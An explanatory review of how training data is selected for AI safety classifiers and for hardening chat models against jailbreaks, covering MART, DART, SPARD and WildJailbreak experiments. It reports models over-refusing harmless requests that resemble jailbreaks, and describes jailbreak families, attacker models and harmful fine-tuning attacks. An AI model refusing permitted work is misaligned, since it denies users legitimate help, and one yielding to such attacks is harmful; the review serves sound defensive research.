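Since each chosen post brought five variations with it, the emergency counts probably represent 2, 4, 0 and 5 original posts.

Hassan and colleagues don't explain the zero, but it could result from how core-set selection works. The method selects posts by their distance from one another, and a rare category need not be far from the common ones. A post about a burglary may use much the same words as a request for legal advice, and a post about finding an antidote may resemble a medical question. Once the core set includes some legal and medical posts, it already covers the emergencies near them. The method then selects posts that are far from everything else, and some of those may only be oddly worded. Almost a third of the core set was harmless, the largest share for any method.

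Clustered selection gives small groups more than their proportional share. Suppose there are ten clusters, and most of the emergencies are in one that holds 3% of the pool. The method takes two posts from that cluster in every round, or ten in total, while random selection would take about three. Selecting uncertain examples also helps, because the starting data contained only five emergencies and the classifier was probably unsure about new ones.

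Chance could also explain much of the difference. Emergencies make up 3% of the test posts. If the pool has the same share, a random draw of 100 posts will contain none about 5% of the time and five or more about 19% of the time. Each method produced only one set, so the counts are weak evidence that clustering reliably finds rare categories.

### Small gains in the classifiers' scores

Hassan and colleagues scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of posts assigned to a category that belong there) with recall (the share of posts in the category that the classifier finds). They averaged the F1 scores of the six categories, giving each equal weight. These are the results with the generated variations included:

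| Model | Random | Uncertain | Core set | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-cased | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| bert-base-uncased | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| roberta-base | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| distilbert-base-cased | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

Clustered selection beat random selection on four of the five models, by an average of 3.8 points across all five. Uncertain and core-set selection each beat random by less than two points on average. The article's text gives 66.0 for roberta-base with random selection, but its table lists that score for bert-base-uncased.

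Every category has equal weight in the average F1, so the 82 emergency posts in the test set count for a sixth of it. A 26-point rise in the F1 for emergencies alone would produce roberta-base's whole gain of 4.4 points. Its accuracy over all posts was nearly the same with clustered selection (79.5%) as with random selection (78.9%). Distilbert-base-cased became less accurate with clustered selection, even though its average F1 rose by more than seven points.

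Hassan and colleagues report no repeat runs, and some of their results suggest that scores vary a lot from run to run. For example, distilbert-base-uncased scored 57.1 after training on only the 150 starting posts, but 40.8 after training on those plus 100 randomly chosen posts, with no generated variations. Adding correctly labelled posts should not lower the score that much, so a gap of four or five points between two methods may be due to chance.

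The generated variations made more difference than the choice of posts. With random selection, they raised the average score of the five models from 52.0 to 64.0. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the variations tripled the amount of data. But a developer with a fixed budget for labels would have gained more here by generating rewordings than by changing the selection rule.

In samples of 100 errors for each method, fewer of roberta-base's errors with clustered selection were on emergencies and more were on harmless posts. For example, it labelled "Can I Learn to Like Exercise?" as self-harm. The equivalent mistake in a chatbot would be over-refusal.

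### Rare content and richer pools

OpenAI had a more extreme shortage of examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes the company's moderation classifier, which scores each text for eight kinds of undesired content. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so someone reading prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 to find one.

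Markov and colleagues selected training texts in three ways. Some were chosen at random, so that the training data would still resemble ordinary traffic. Others came from texts that the current classifier scored above a threshold, which were likely to be undesired. The rest came from uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts with scores closest to 0.5. The researchers then reweighted the combined selection to make it more varied.

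They compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both classifiers started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and the method chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. About 40% of the actively selected texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively selected texts and 0.03% of the random ones, which is about 13 examples and fewer than one, respectively, in a batch of 2,000.

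After three rounds, the classifier trained with active selection was better in every category. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises towards 1 as a classifier finds more of the undesired texts with fewer false alarms. They plot the results without listing the values, but report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. A tenfold gain requires a starting score of at most 0.1. In another of their experiments, a classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm.

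The experiment did not isolate the effect of uncertainty sampling, because the mixture also included high-scoring texts. Much of the benefit probably came from finding more undesired texts of any sort. A developer choosing among known jailbreaks doesn't need to find undesired texts, because every example in the pool is already an attack.

A later study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using a pool already rich in relevant examples. A language model first narrowed 278,000 comments to about 26,000 that discussed immigration. The researchers drew 5,000 of these for human labelling, aiming for about 40% to be hostile, and kept 3,800 as the training pool. Each method started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 more in each of ten rounds.

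Hakimi and colleagues tested entropy, core-set selection and two more elaborate rules, using four language models and ten random seeds. None reliably beat random selection. The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than the Reddit comparison. The result also fits the idea that active selection helps most when useful examples are scarce. Another possible reason is that the comments that most confused the classifier had the least reliable labels, since the human labellers often disagreed about what counted as hostile.

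### Cluster-Margin in ShieldGemma

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Cluster-Margin, the rule designed for very large batches, to prepare the training data for a family of Google safety classifiers. The team began with 134,000 texts. Language models had written 120,000 of them, including 10,000 meant to be especially difficult, and the rest came from a public set of conversations collected by Anthropic. Three people would label each text, so the team first reduced the set to 15,000. They clustered the texts by their embeddings and used Gemma 1, an earlier Google model, to estimate the probability $p$ that each text broke any of the safety policies. The margin was $|p-\tfrac12|$, and the team kept the texts with the smallest margins, along with 10% of those with large margins. They then drew from the clusters in turn.

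Suppose the texts they kept fell into three clusters of 2, 5 and 100, and they wanted nine. Taking turns among the clusters gives 2 texts from the smallest, 4 from the middle one and 3 from the largest. A random draw of nine would take between eight and nine from the largest cluster on average.

The team kept some large-margin texts in case Gemma was confidently wrong about them. The same precaution could catch some jailbreaks that uncertainty sampling would miss.

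Zeng and colleagues did not train a classifier on 15,000 randomly chosen texts for comparison. On two public tests, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outscored Llama Guard, a classifier of similar size from Meta, by an average of 10.8 points in area under the precision-recall curve. The two had about the same number of training examples but different base models and data sources, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Google's own test set doesn't isolate it either, because its 4,500 texts went through the same selection as the training data.

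*Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Cluster-Margin, compared it with random selection on 9 million photographs. To match random selection's best score, Cluster-Margin needed 52% as many labels with batches of 100,000 and 35% as many with batches of a million. At the smaller batch size, plain margin sampling also did better than random selection, but core-set selection did about the same as random. These results support mixing uncertainty with variety when batches are huge, but a safety team choosing a few thousand jailbreaks has much less redundancy to remove.

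### Choosing examples to preserve a chatbot's refusals

Uncertainty has been less useful in at least one test on chat models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses while the model keeps writing new ones. Selecting the prompts with the highest entropy, then filtering the response pairs by the gap between their reward scores, gave little or no benefit over random selection. The proposed explanation is that the model's fresh responses already provide rich training material, and that pretraining has left less for careful selection to add. The experiment tried only this one strategy and did not include models of 70 billion parameters or more.

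Two other studies report clearer gains on a narrower problem. Fine-tuning a chatbot for a new task can weaken its refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour limits the damage, and these studies tested which examples to include.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. Some examples in the pool paired a harmful request with a refusal, others gave a safe answer to a harmful request, and others involved harmless requests. In preliminary trials with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests worked best. One of their selection methods therefore uses only these refusals and draws evenly from each category of harm.

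The table compares this method with random selection from the whole pool. An automatic judge rated the harmfulness of responses to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The attack success rates come from SALAD-Bench, a separate safety test that includes prompts strengthened with jailbreak techniques.

| Examples added | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, selected | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
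|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

At 150 examples, the confidence intervals for the two harmfulness scores do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. By 1,000 examples, the scores are almost the same. Linear interpolation between the random-selection results at 150 and 250 examples suggests that about 205 random examples would do as well as 150 selected ones. Selection therefore reduces the number of training examples needed by about 55, a modest benefit when the pool already contains the responses.

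The method draws evenly from the harm categories and uses only refusals, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these two choices. At 150 examples, balancing the categories without restricting the type of response gave a harmfulness score of 1.32, and restricting the set to refusals reduced this to 1.19. Pham and colleagues did not include a random selection of refusals at this size, so some or all of the benefit of balanced categories might disappear when every example is a refusal.

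Pham and colleagues also tested the method on two versions of Llama 3 and on models from the Qwen and Mistral families, with 50 and 100 examples. Harmfulness was lower than with random selection in all eight comparisons, though for Mistral with 100 examples the scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.72.

Over-refusal rose as they added safety examples. They measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They did not compare the selection methods at equal rates of over-refusal. This matters because a random set includes some harmless requests with helpful answers, while the selected set has none.

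### Relevance and variety in SPARD

In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who puts harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on school mathematics and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the mathematics data. With no defence, the share of harmful test requests that drew a harmful response (attack success) rose from an average of 19.0% before fine-tuning to 87.9% afterwards.

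Their defence checks the model after every ordinary training step. If the loss on a safe example, $L_{\text{safe}}$, is above a limit $\tau$, it corrects the new weights $\theta^+$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^+-\min\!\Big(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}-\tau}{\|g\|^2},\,\eta\Big)\,g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the safe loss. A step of $-\alpha g$ lowers the loss by about $\alpha\|g\|^2$, so the fraction is the smallest correction that should bring the loss back to its limit. The cap $\eta$ prevents very large corrections, which would damage the model's performance on mathematics.

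The safe examples pair harmful requests with safe responses. Chen and colleagues choose a set $S$ that is relevant to the fine-tuning data but also varied, by giving each possible set a probability

$$P(S)\propto\Big(\prod_{i\in S}q_i^{2\beta}\Big)\det(K_S).$$

The relevance $q_i$ is the similarity between safe example $i$ and the closest example in the fine-tuning data. The exponent $\beta$, set to 4 in the paper, controls how much relevance counts. The matrix $K_S$ contains the similarities between the chosen examples, and its determinant shrinks as those examples become more alike. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$.

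If two safe examples each have a relevance of 0.95 and their similarity to each other is 0.95, their score is $0.95^{16}\times(1-0.95^2)\approx0.043$. Replacing one of them with a less relevant but quite different example, with a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.2 to the other, raises the score to about 0.274. The varied pair is therefore more than six times as probable. Chen and colleagues avoid checking every possible set by adding one example at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most.

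With the correction step, average attack success was 15.9% for random safe examples, 16.5% for the most relevant ones and 9.5% for examples chosen by both relevance and variety. Accuracy on mathematics was between 85% and 86% in all three cases. Selecting by relevance alone did no better than selecting at random, apparently because the most relevant examples were too similar to one another.

The correction step reduced attack success far more than the choice of examples did. Without it, the combined rule gave an attack success rate of 74.9%, while a simple defence that mixed in the same proportion of random safe examples gave 73.6%. A useful difference between selection rules under one training method can therefore disappear under another. Chen and colleagues do not report variation between runs and did not measure over-refusal.

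Their selection rule also uses information that a developer preparing for new jailbreaks would lack. Its relevance score depends on the fine-tuning data, including the attacker's examples. The safe examples, the attacker's examples and the test requests all come from the same four datasets, two of which are rewordings of the other two. The rule can therefore select safe responses to requests very similar to the attacker's. This approach is reasonable for a company that can inspect a customer's data before training on it, but the results provide little evidence about protection against unfamiliar attacks.

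### Variety of subject and variety of disguise

None of these studies withheld a jailbreak family from a pool of attacks and then compared selection rules on that family. Pham and colleagues' attack success results come closest. Their safety examples were mostly direct requests, so many of the jailbreak techniques in the test were probably new to the safety data. But they combined the results for all the techniques, and their method chose among subjects and types of response rather than among jailbreaks, so the results cannot show which jailbreaks to train on.

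The studies that selected for variety generally chose examples that differed in subject or overall similarity, which does not guarantee variety in how harmful content is disguised. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier performed poorly on misspellings and other adversarial inputs, such as words with spaces between the letters, despite active selection of training data from real traffic.

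To find varied jailbreak techniques, a developer could take one set of harmful requests and write each one in every jailbreak style. Clusters that remained after accounting for the request would then reflect technique more than subject. Clustered selection might help with a technique that appears only a few times in such a pool, as it may have helped with emergencies on Reddit.

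## DART: training on prompts the model rarely resists

The studies so far selected examples from a fixed pool. Developers can instead train a second language model to write attacks, so that the pool changes as the target model improves. *DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) added a selection rule to this approach, under which the target trains on attacks that it resisted in only one of several attempts. It built on an earlier system, MART, which was also its baseline.

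### MART's threshold rule

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. One copy became the attacker and the other the target. The attacker first practised on about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people. Each round then had five steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts modelled on ones that worked in the previous round.
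2. The target answers each prompt once.
3. Two reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer, score it for safety and for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is below a threshold, the prompt joins the attacker's training data.
5. If the safety and helpfulness scores are both above their thresholds, the prompt and answer join the target's training data.

The target therefore trains on prompts it has just handled well. The helpfulness threshold excludes curt refusals. For example, a flat refusal to write an insulting tweet failed because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness, despite scoring 0.91 for safety. An answer to a question about avoiding taxes passed, with 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, because it warned that evasion is illegal and listed legal ways to save.

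Ge and colleagues tried safety thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and helpfulness thresholds from 0 to 0.6. Results were fairly stable across these ranges, though a safety threshold of 0.8 with a helpfulness threshold of 0.4 worked best. Looser thresholds let in more data but did not always produce a better model.

After four rounds, the violation rate (the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer) had fallen from 17.2% to 8.0% on Ge and colleagues' own test, according to human judges. On Anthropic Harmless, a public set of adversarial prompts, it fell from 12.1% to 4.9%. When scored with the safety reward model, which was also used to select the training data, the rate on the first test fell more steeply, from 31.4% to 4.8%. By then only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts succeeded. Ge and colleagues stopped there because they struggled to gather enough training data for another round.

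The DART paper also tested optimised suffixes in place of the attacker. These drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost their effect once the target had trained on them, and the target improved only modestly on ordinary written prompts. The attacks that were strongest at the start were therefore not the most useful to train on.

### Selecting prompts with exactly one good answer

DART uses two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, an attacker and a target. The attacker rewrites prompts from a pool of 225,263 texts that a toxicity detector picked from a large web collection. The target answers each rewritten prompt $A$ times, and two reward models score the answers much as in MART. Jiang and colleagues assume that prompts that are hard to defend against are valuable, so they keep a prompt only if exactly one of its answers passes both reward models' thresholds. The target then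 trains on that answer.

Let $s$ be the probability that any one answer passes. If the answers are independent, the chance that the rule selects the prompt is

$$P(s)=A\,s\,(1-s)^{A-1}.$$

The one success can come on any of the $A$ attempts, and each of these outcomes has probability $s(1-s)^{A-1}$. The derivative is

$$P'(s)=A(1-s)^{A-2}(1-As),$$

which is positive when $s$ is below $1/A$ and negative when it is above. The rule therefore most often selects prompts that the model handles well one time in $A$.

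Jiang and colleagues do not give the value of $A$, so the table uses $A=5$ as an illustration. It also compares DART's rule with MART's. In its last round, MART sampled several answers per prompt and kept one at random from those that passed, so the third column shows the chance that at least one of five answers passes.

| Chance of a good answer, $s$ | MART, one answer | MART, five answers | DART, exactly one of five |
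|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

DART's rule almost never selects prompts that the target already handles well, which both versions of MART's rule favour. It also differs from uncertainty sampling, which would rank the prompt at $s=0.5$ first, but how much it differs depends on the number of attempts, $A$. With two attempts, the formula becomes $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at $s=0.5$ and ranks prompts exactly as uncertainty sampling does. With ten, a prompt at $s=0.1$ has a 39% chance of selection and one at $s=0.5$ has a 1% chance.

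DART's rule needs many answers for each example it keeps. Suppose a pool has 800 prompts at $s=0.9$, 150 at $s=0.5$ and 50 at $s=0.2$. MART's one-answer rule would keep about 805 of them, only 10 of which come from the hardest group. DART's rule with $A=5$ would keep about 44, including 20 or 21 from the hardest group, but the target would have to generate 5,000 answers. The rule also keeps fewer examples as training succeeds, unless the attacker finds new weaknesses.

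Like hardest-first selection, the rule can't use a prompt that the model never resists ($s=0$). This is a serious limit for unfamiliar attack families, where the model may fail every time. MART had a similar shortage in its first round, when few answers passed, so Ge and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt while generating answers. DART could do the same. It could also make more attempts, but at $s=0.01$ it would need about 100 to bring the chance of selection to its peak of 37%.

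A prompt can have a low $s$ even if the attack never works. Suppose the model refuses a prompt every time, but only one refusal in five is helpful enough to pass. Then $s=0.2$ and the prompt has the highest possible chance of selection, although no answer was harmful and its hardness score would be zero. Training on such prompts might improve the quality of refusals, which is useful but different from teaching the model to resist attacks that currently work.

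The pseudocode in *DART* does not quite match this description, because it resets the count of good answers at the start of each pass through the prompts rather than for each prompt. The derivation here follows the written explanation, in which the rule selects a prompt that the model has successfully defended against only once.

### A small advantage and an unreliable judge

On Anthropic Harmless, human judges found violations in 34.3% of the untreated model's answers, 20% after training with a reimplementation of MART and 16% after training with DART. The safety reward model's rates were in the same order, at 18.9%, 14.4% and 11.6%.

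The human comparison probably used a small sample. All the human-judged rates that Jiang and colleagues report end in .0, .3 or .7, as percentages of 300 prompts would. If there were 300, DART's four-point advantage over MART was 12 prompts. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 percentage points if the two sets of results were independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

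Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with safety reward models of different quality. They had found many bad labels in the public data used to train the first reward model, so they relabelled part of it by hand.

| Reward model's training examples | Its accuracy | Violations, MART | Violations, DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,573, original labels | 55.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| 3,000, relabelled | 64.1% | 24.3% | 20.7% |
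| 7,837, relabelled | 65.3% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

DART did better than MART each time, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance. But improving the reward model lowered DART's violation rate by almost 17 points, about four times the largest gap between the two methods. With the worst reward model, training with MART's loop made the target model no safer.

A selection rule that favours hard prompts is especially vulnerable to a poor judge. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 65% of safe answers and 65% of unsafe ones. If the model answers a prompt safely 20 times in 100, the judge will pass 13 of the 20 safe answers and 28 of the 80 unsafe ones, so about two-thirds of the passing answers would teach the model to comply. For a prompt that the model answers safely 90 times in 100, the figure is only about 6%. A strict threshold should remove some of these mistakes, so the problem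 may be smaller in practice, but a developer using this rule would benefit from having people check a sample of the selected answers.

### Separating the selection rule from the diversity filter

DART also trains its attacker only on successful prompts that differ enough from those already in the attacker's training data, whereas MART's attacker trains on any successful prompt. DART measures this difference with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share.

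Jiang and colleagues added the selection rule and the diversity filter to the MART baseline separately. Each raised the target's safety scores, and combining them raised the scores further. This is reasonable evidence that the selection rule helps by itself, but the paper shows it only as curves of reward-model scores, and human raters evaluated only the full system.

The comparison is also with MART's threshold rule rather than with random selection. Both methods have the same cap on new examples, but they will train on equal numbers only if both reach the cap. DART's rule also uses several answers per prompt, while MART normally uses one. A better control would draw the same number of examples at random from all the prompts with at least one good answer. This would show whether training on a prompt the model rarely resists helps more than training on one it usually resists.

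Jiang and colleagues ran two other experiments relevant to choosing attacks. In one, they kept using the original version of either the attacker or the target to select data, which left the target less safe than using up-to-date versions of both. In the other, they trained an attacker on the rewrites that lowered the target's safety score most. From the fifth round, its attacks became much more damaging to the original target, but training against the attacker with the diversity filter made the target safer. The two attackers were trained differently, so this doesn't test selection from one pool, but it agrees with MART's result for optimised suffixes, where stronger attacks made worse training data.

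The published version, *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), or APRT, applies active learning to the attacker instead. Jiang and colleagues no longer require exactly one success. If fewer than a set number of attempts succeed, they keep one of the successes at random. This again favours cases that are difficult for the model being trained, which is now the attacker, so the paper adds no evidence about which attacks a target should train on.

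### Tests on unfamiliar attacks and harmless prompts

DART's main tests do not show whether it protects against an unseen family of attacks. Jiang and colleagues trained its attacker to rewrite prompts using 960 text pairs, made by translating harmful English into Chinese and back. The first attacks were therefore closer to paraphrases than to role-play or encoded requests, and filtering by word overlap would not necessarily lead to new techniques. The Anthropic Harmless dataset comes from a different source than the attacks, but the results are not broken down by jailbreak technique. The safety reward model had also trained on another part of that dataset, so the test was not fully independent of the selection process.

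Neither MART nor DART measured over-refusal directly. Both kept roughly the same scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but MART lost 3% to 4% on its own helpfulness test.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, later ran MART on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them with attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. MART trains on single prompts, so this family of attacks was probably new to it. After three rounds, attack success fell from 74.5% to 48.5% on Zephyr and from 50.5% to 36.5% on Llama 2. The false refusal rate on XSTest also fell, from 28.3% to 25.5% and from 34.0% to 27.1% respectively. These refusal figures need some caution because the paper's table shows a fall for Guo and colleagues' own method, while its text reports a 5.62% increase. General ability declined on both models.

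In more recent loops, the results can depend heavily on the target. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning. The paper's own system, also called ReSI, collects successful attacks from three generators, including MAGIC, and uses an automated research agent to find a good way to train on them. It accepts an updated model only if safety improves and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless prompts about as well as before. The test attack, X-Teaming, adapts over several messages and was not used in training.

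| Model | X-Teaming success, before | After MAGIC | After ReSI | Harmless prompts answered, before | After MAGIC | After ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100.0% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 96.0% | 83.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

MAGIC protected Qwen well but barely helped DeepSeek. On Ministral, it improved safety modestly but greatly increased over-refusal. ReSI protected all three models with little or no loss on harmless prompts. ReSI's search changed the attack sources, the training method and the mix of safety and general data at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of attacks alone.

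## Training on the hardest prompts instead of a random sample

The DART experiments don't show how much a model gains from training on difficult prompts, because they include no random sample of the same size for comparison. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison and also checked whether the trained models refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

### Measuring hardness with 64 responses

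Gupta and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests rewritten with tricks real users had tried. Two Llama 3 chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, each answered every prompt 64 times. They measured a prompt's hardness as the share of those answers that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful.

| Result over 64 answers | 8B model | 3B model |
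|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Sometimes harmful (eligible) | 2,388 | 2,488 |
| Always harmful | 5 | 8 |

Only the eligible prompts went into training, because the model learns little from a prompt that never works, and a prompt that always works produces no safe answers from the model to train on. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write the missing answers and the target model could then rephrase them. This would make little difference for the five or eight prompts affected here, but it would matter for a new attack family that succeeds every time.

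Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If refusing scores 1, complying scores 0, and a share $s$ of the answers are refusals, the variance of the scores is $s(1-s)$. This is zero when the model always refuses or always complies, because then there is no better answer to learn from. *CHASE* added a second stage of ordinary training on good refusals. Where the model had produced none, another model wrote one, which made it possible to keep the prompts that Gupta and colleagues had to drop.

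The boundary of the eligible pool depends on the number of answers. If the true hardness of a prompt is $h$, the chance that 64 independent answers include no harmful one is

$$(1-h)^{64}.$$

This is about 53% for $h=0.01$, so the "never harmful" group probably includes many prompts that work occasionally. It is only about 4% for $h=0.05$.

Most eligible prompts were not very hard. On the 8B model, 741 of the 2,388 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and only 115 succeeded at least 80% of the time. The hardest half therefore includes prompts with a hardness as low as about 0.09, or 6 harmful answers in 64. Near that cutoff, the standard error of a measured score is almost 0.04, so which half a prompt falls into depends partly on chance.

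The published distribution implies an average hardness of roughly 0.38 in the hardest half and 0.21 in a random half. The two sets overlap, since about half of any random sample comes from the hardest half. The experiment therefore replaces about 600 easy prompts with 600 harder ones and keeps the other 600 or so.

Both sets had also been through the same filter, which removed prompts that never worked. A random draw of 1,194 prompts from the original 5,000 would have contained about 620 of these. The experiment therefore tests whether ranking prompts by hardness helps after filtering, but not how much the filter itself contributed.

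### Results with and without harmless lookalikes

Training on attacks alone made both models refuse far too many harmless requests. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half of the prompts cut attack success on WildJailbreak's test prompts from 11.5% to 2.1%, and training on a random half cut it to 3.1%. But refusals of harmless lookalikes, innocent requests with the role-play and elaborate framing of a jailbreak, rose from 22.4% to 83.8% with the hardest half and 78.6% with the random half. On the 3B model, the two halves gave similar results. Attack success was 0.9% with the random half and 1.1% with the hardest half, and lookalike refusals were 91.4% and 90.0%. Attack success was so low after either kind of training that the choice of prompts could make little difference.

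Gupta and colleagues also trained models on only ordinary harmless prompts. Refusals of lookalike prompts rose by at most 10 points, so most of the over-refusal came from the attacks in the training data rather than fine-tuning itself.

To fix this, they alternated each attack with a harmless prompt that resembled one. They sampled these lookalikes from WildJailbreak, had the model answer each one four times, and kept those where it complied at least once. They then trained the model on one of its own helpful answers to each. The hardest-attack and random-attack training sets had the same lookalikes in the same positions, so only the attacks differed.

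| Test | 8B, before | 8B, hardest | 8B, random | 3B, before | 3B, hardest | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 11.5% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 20.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, WildGuardMix | 3.2% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Refusals, WildJailbreak lookalikes | 22.4% | 49.0% | 30.0% | 14.3% | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Refusals, WildGuardMix lookalikes | 20.2% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 21.8% | 72.5% | 54.5% |
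| Refusals, plain harmless prompts | 4.5% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 5.1% | 19.0% | 13.7% |

When the training mix included lookalikes, training on the hardest half reduced WildJailbreak attack success by a further 35% on the 8B model and 50% on the 3B model, compared with the random half. It also raised refusals of lookalikes by 11 to 19 points. On plain harmless prompts, the hardest half did better with one model and the random half with the other.

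Training on the random half slightly raised the 8B model's vulnerability to WildGuardMix attacks, from 3.2% to 4.4%. Training on harmless prompts alone raised it to 5.0%, so the lookalikes had probably cancelled most of the benefit of the attacks. Keeping vulnerability at its original level on this test required the harder attacks.

These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error in the tests. WildJailbreak's test set has about 2,000 harmful prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.8 points for the 2.8-point difference on the 8B model. The lookalike test is smaller, with refusal rates that all match whole numbers out of 210, but its 19-point difference is still about four standard errors. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Gupta and colleagues report only one random seed and one random half per model. The agreement between the two models is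 some evidence against it, though both belong to the Llama 3 family.

### A better trade-off, or more caution?

A developer can reduce successful attacks without a selection rule, because removing harmless lookalikes from the training mix also makes the model more cautious. The table therefore compares the two changes by how many points each adds to lookalike refusal for every point it takes off attack success, starting from the random half mixed with lookalikes.

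| Model and test | Switching to the hardest half | Removing all the lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | 9.0 | 9.9 |

In all four cases, switching to harder prompts worsened the other measure less, per point of attack success removed, than removing every lookalike did. But the figure for lookalikes is an average over removing all of them. The first few removals might do less harm per point, since attack success has further to fall at the start. A random half with somewhat fewer lookalikes could then match the hardest half on both measures.

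Gupta and colleagues did not train models with intermediate mixes, which would settle the question. They conclude that hardest-first selection shifts the trade-off towards safety and is not strictly preferable to random selection. That seems right, although the results are also consistent with a small real improvement. Most of the gain from training on the hardest half could probably be achieved by making the model more cautious in some other way.

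They suggest that a random half might teach finer distinctions because it includes milder attacks. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it. A model trained only on the attacks most likely to fool it may learn to refuse any prompt with elaborate framing, while a wider range of attacks gives it more chances to connect refusal with the underlying request.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If a service received equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, then by the 8B WildJailbreak figures, training on the hardest half instead of a random half would make the model wrongly refuse about seven more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. That may be acceptable for requests about nerve agents, but it probably isn't for a fiction-writing tool, where elaborate role-play is normal and much of the harmful material is mild.

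### Order, shared sources and the judge

Gupta and colleagues trained on the hard prompts from hardest to easiest but on the random ones in random order, so part of the difference could come from the order. The learning rate makes this problem worse. After a short warm-up, they lowered it along a cosine curve over one pass through the whole eligible pool, and they report results from the halfway point, when it had fallen to about half its peak. The hardest prompts therefore mostly got the largest updates, while in the random set a prompt's difficulty was unrelated to the size of its update.

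It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Larger updates on hard prompts could exaggerate the benefit of choosing them, but the model saw the mildest prompts of its half last, and the last examples seen in training can have a strong influence.

The tests also closely resemble the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, describes its evaluation sets as held-out but in-domain, meaning that the prompts are new but were produced by the same method. WildGuardMix has the same problem. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, made the dataset's synthetic jailbreaks with the same tool, which picks two to seven tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a harmful request. A test prompt is therefore likely to combine tactics that already appear in the training data.

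That mixing makes it awkward to hold out a family. To test on unseen role-play, for example, a developer would have to remove every training prompt that uses it, including those that combine it with six other tactics. A developer who generated a new pool could do this before measuring hardness, because the tactics are recorded during generation, but removing common tactics would quickly shrink the pool.

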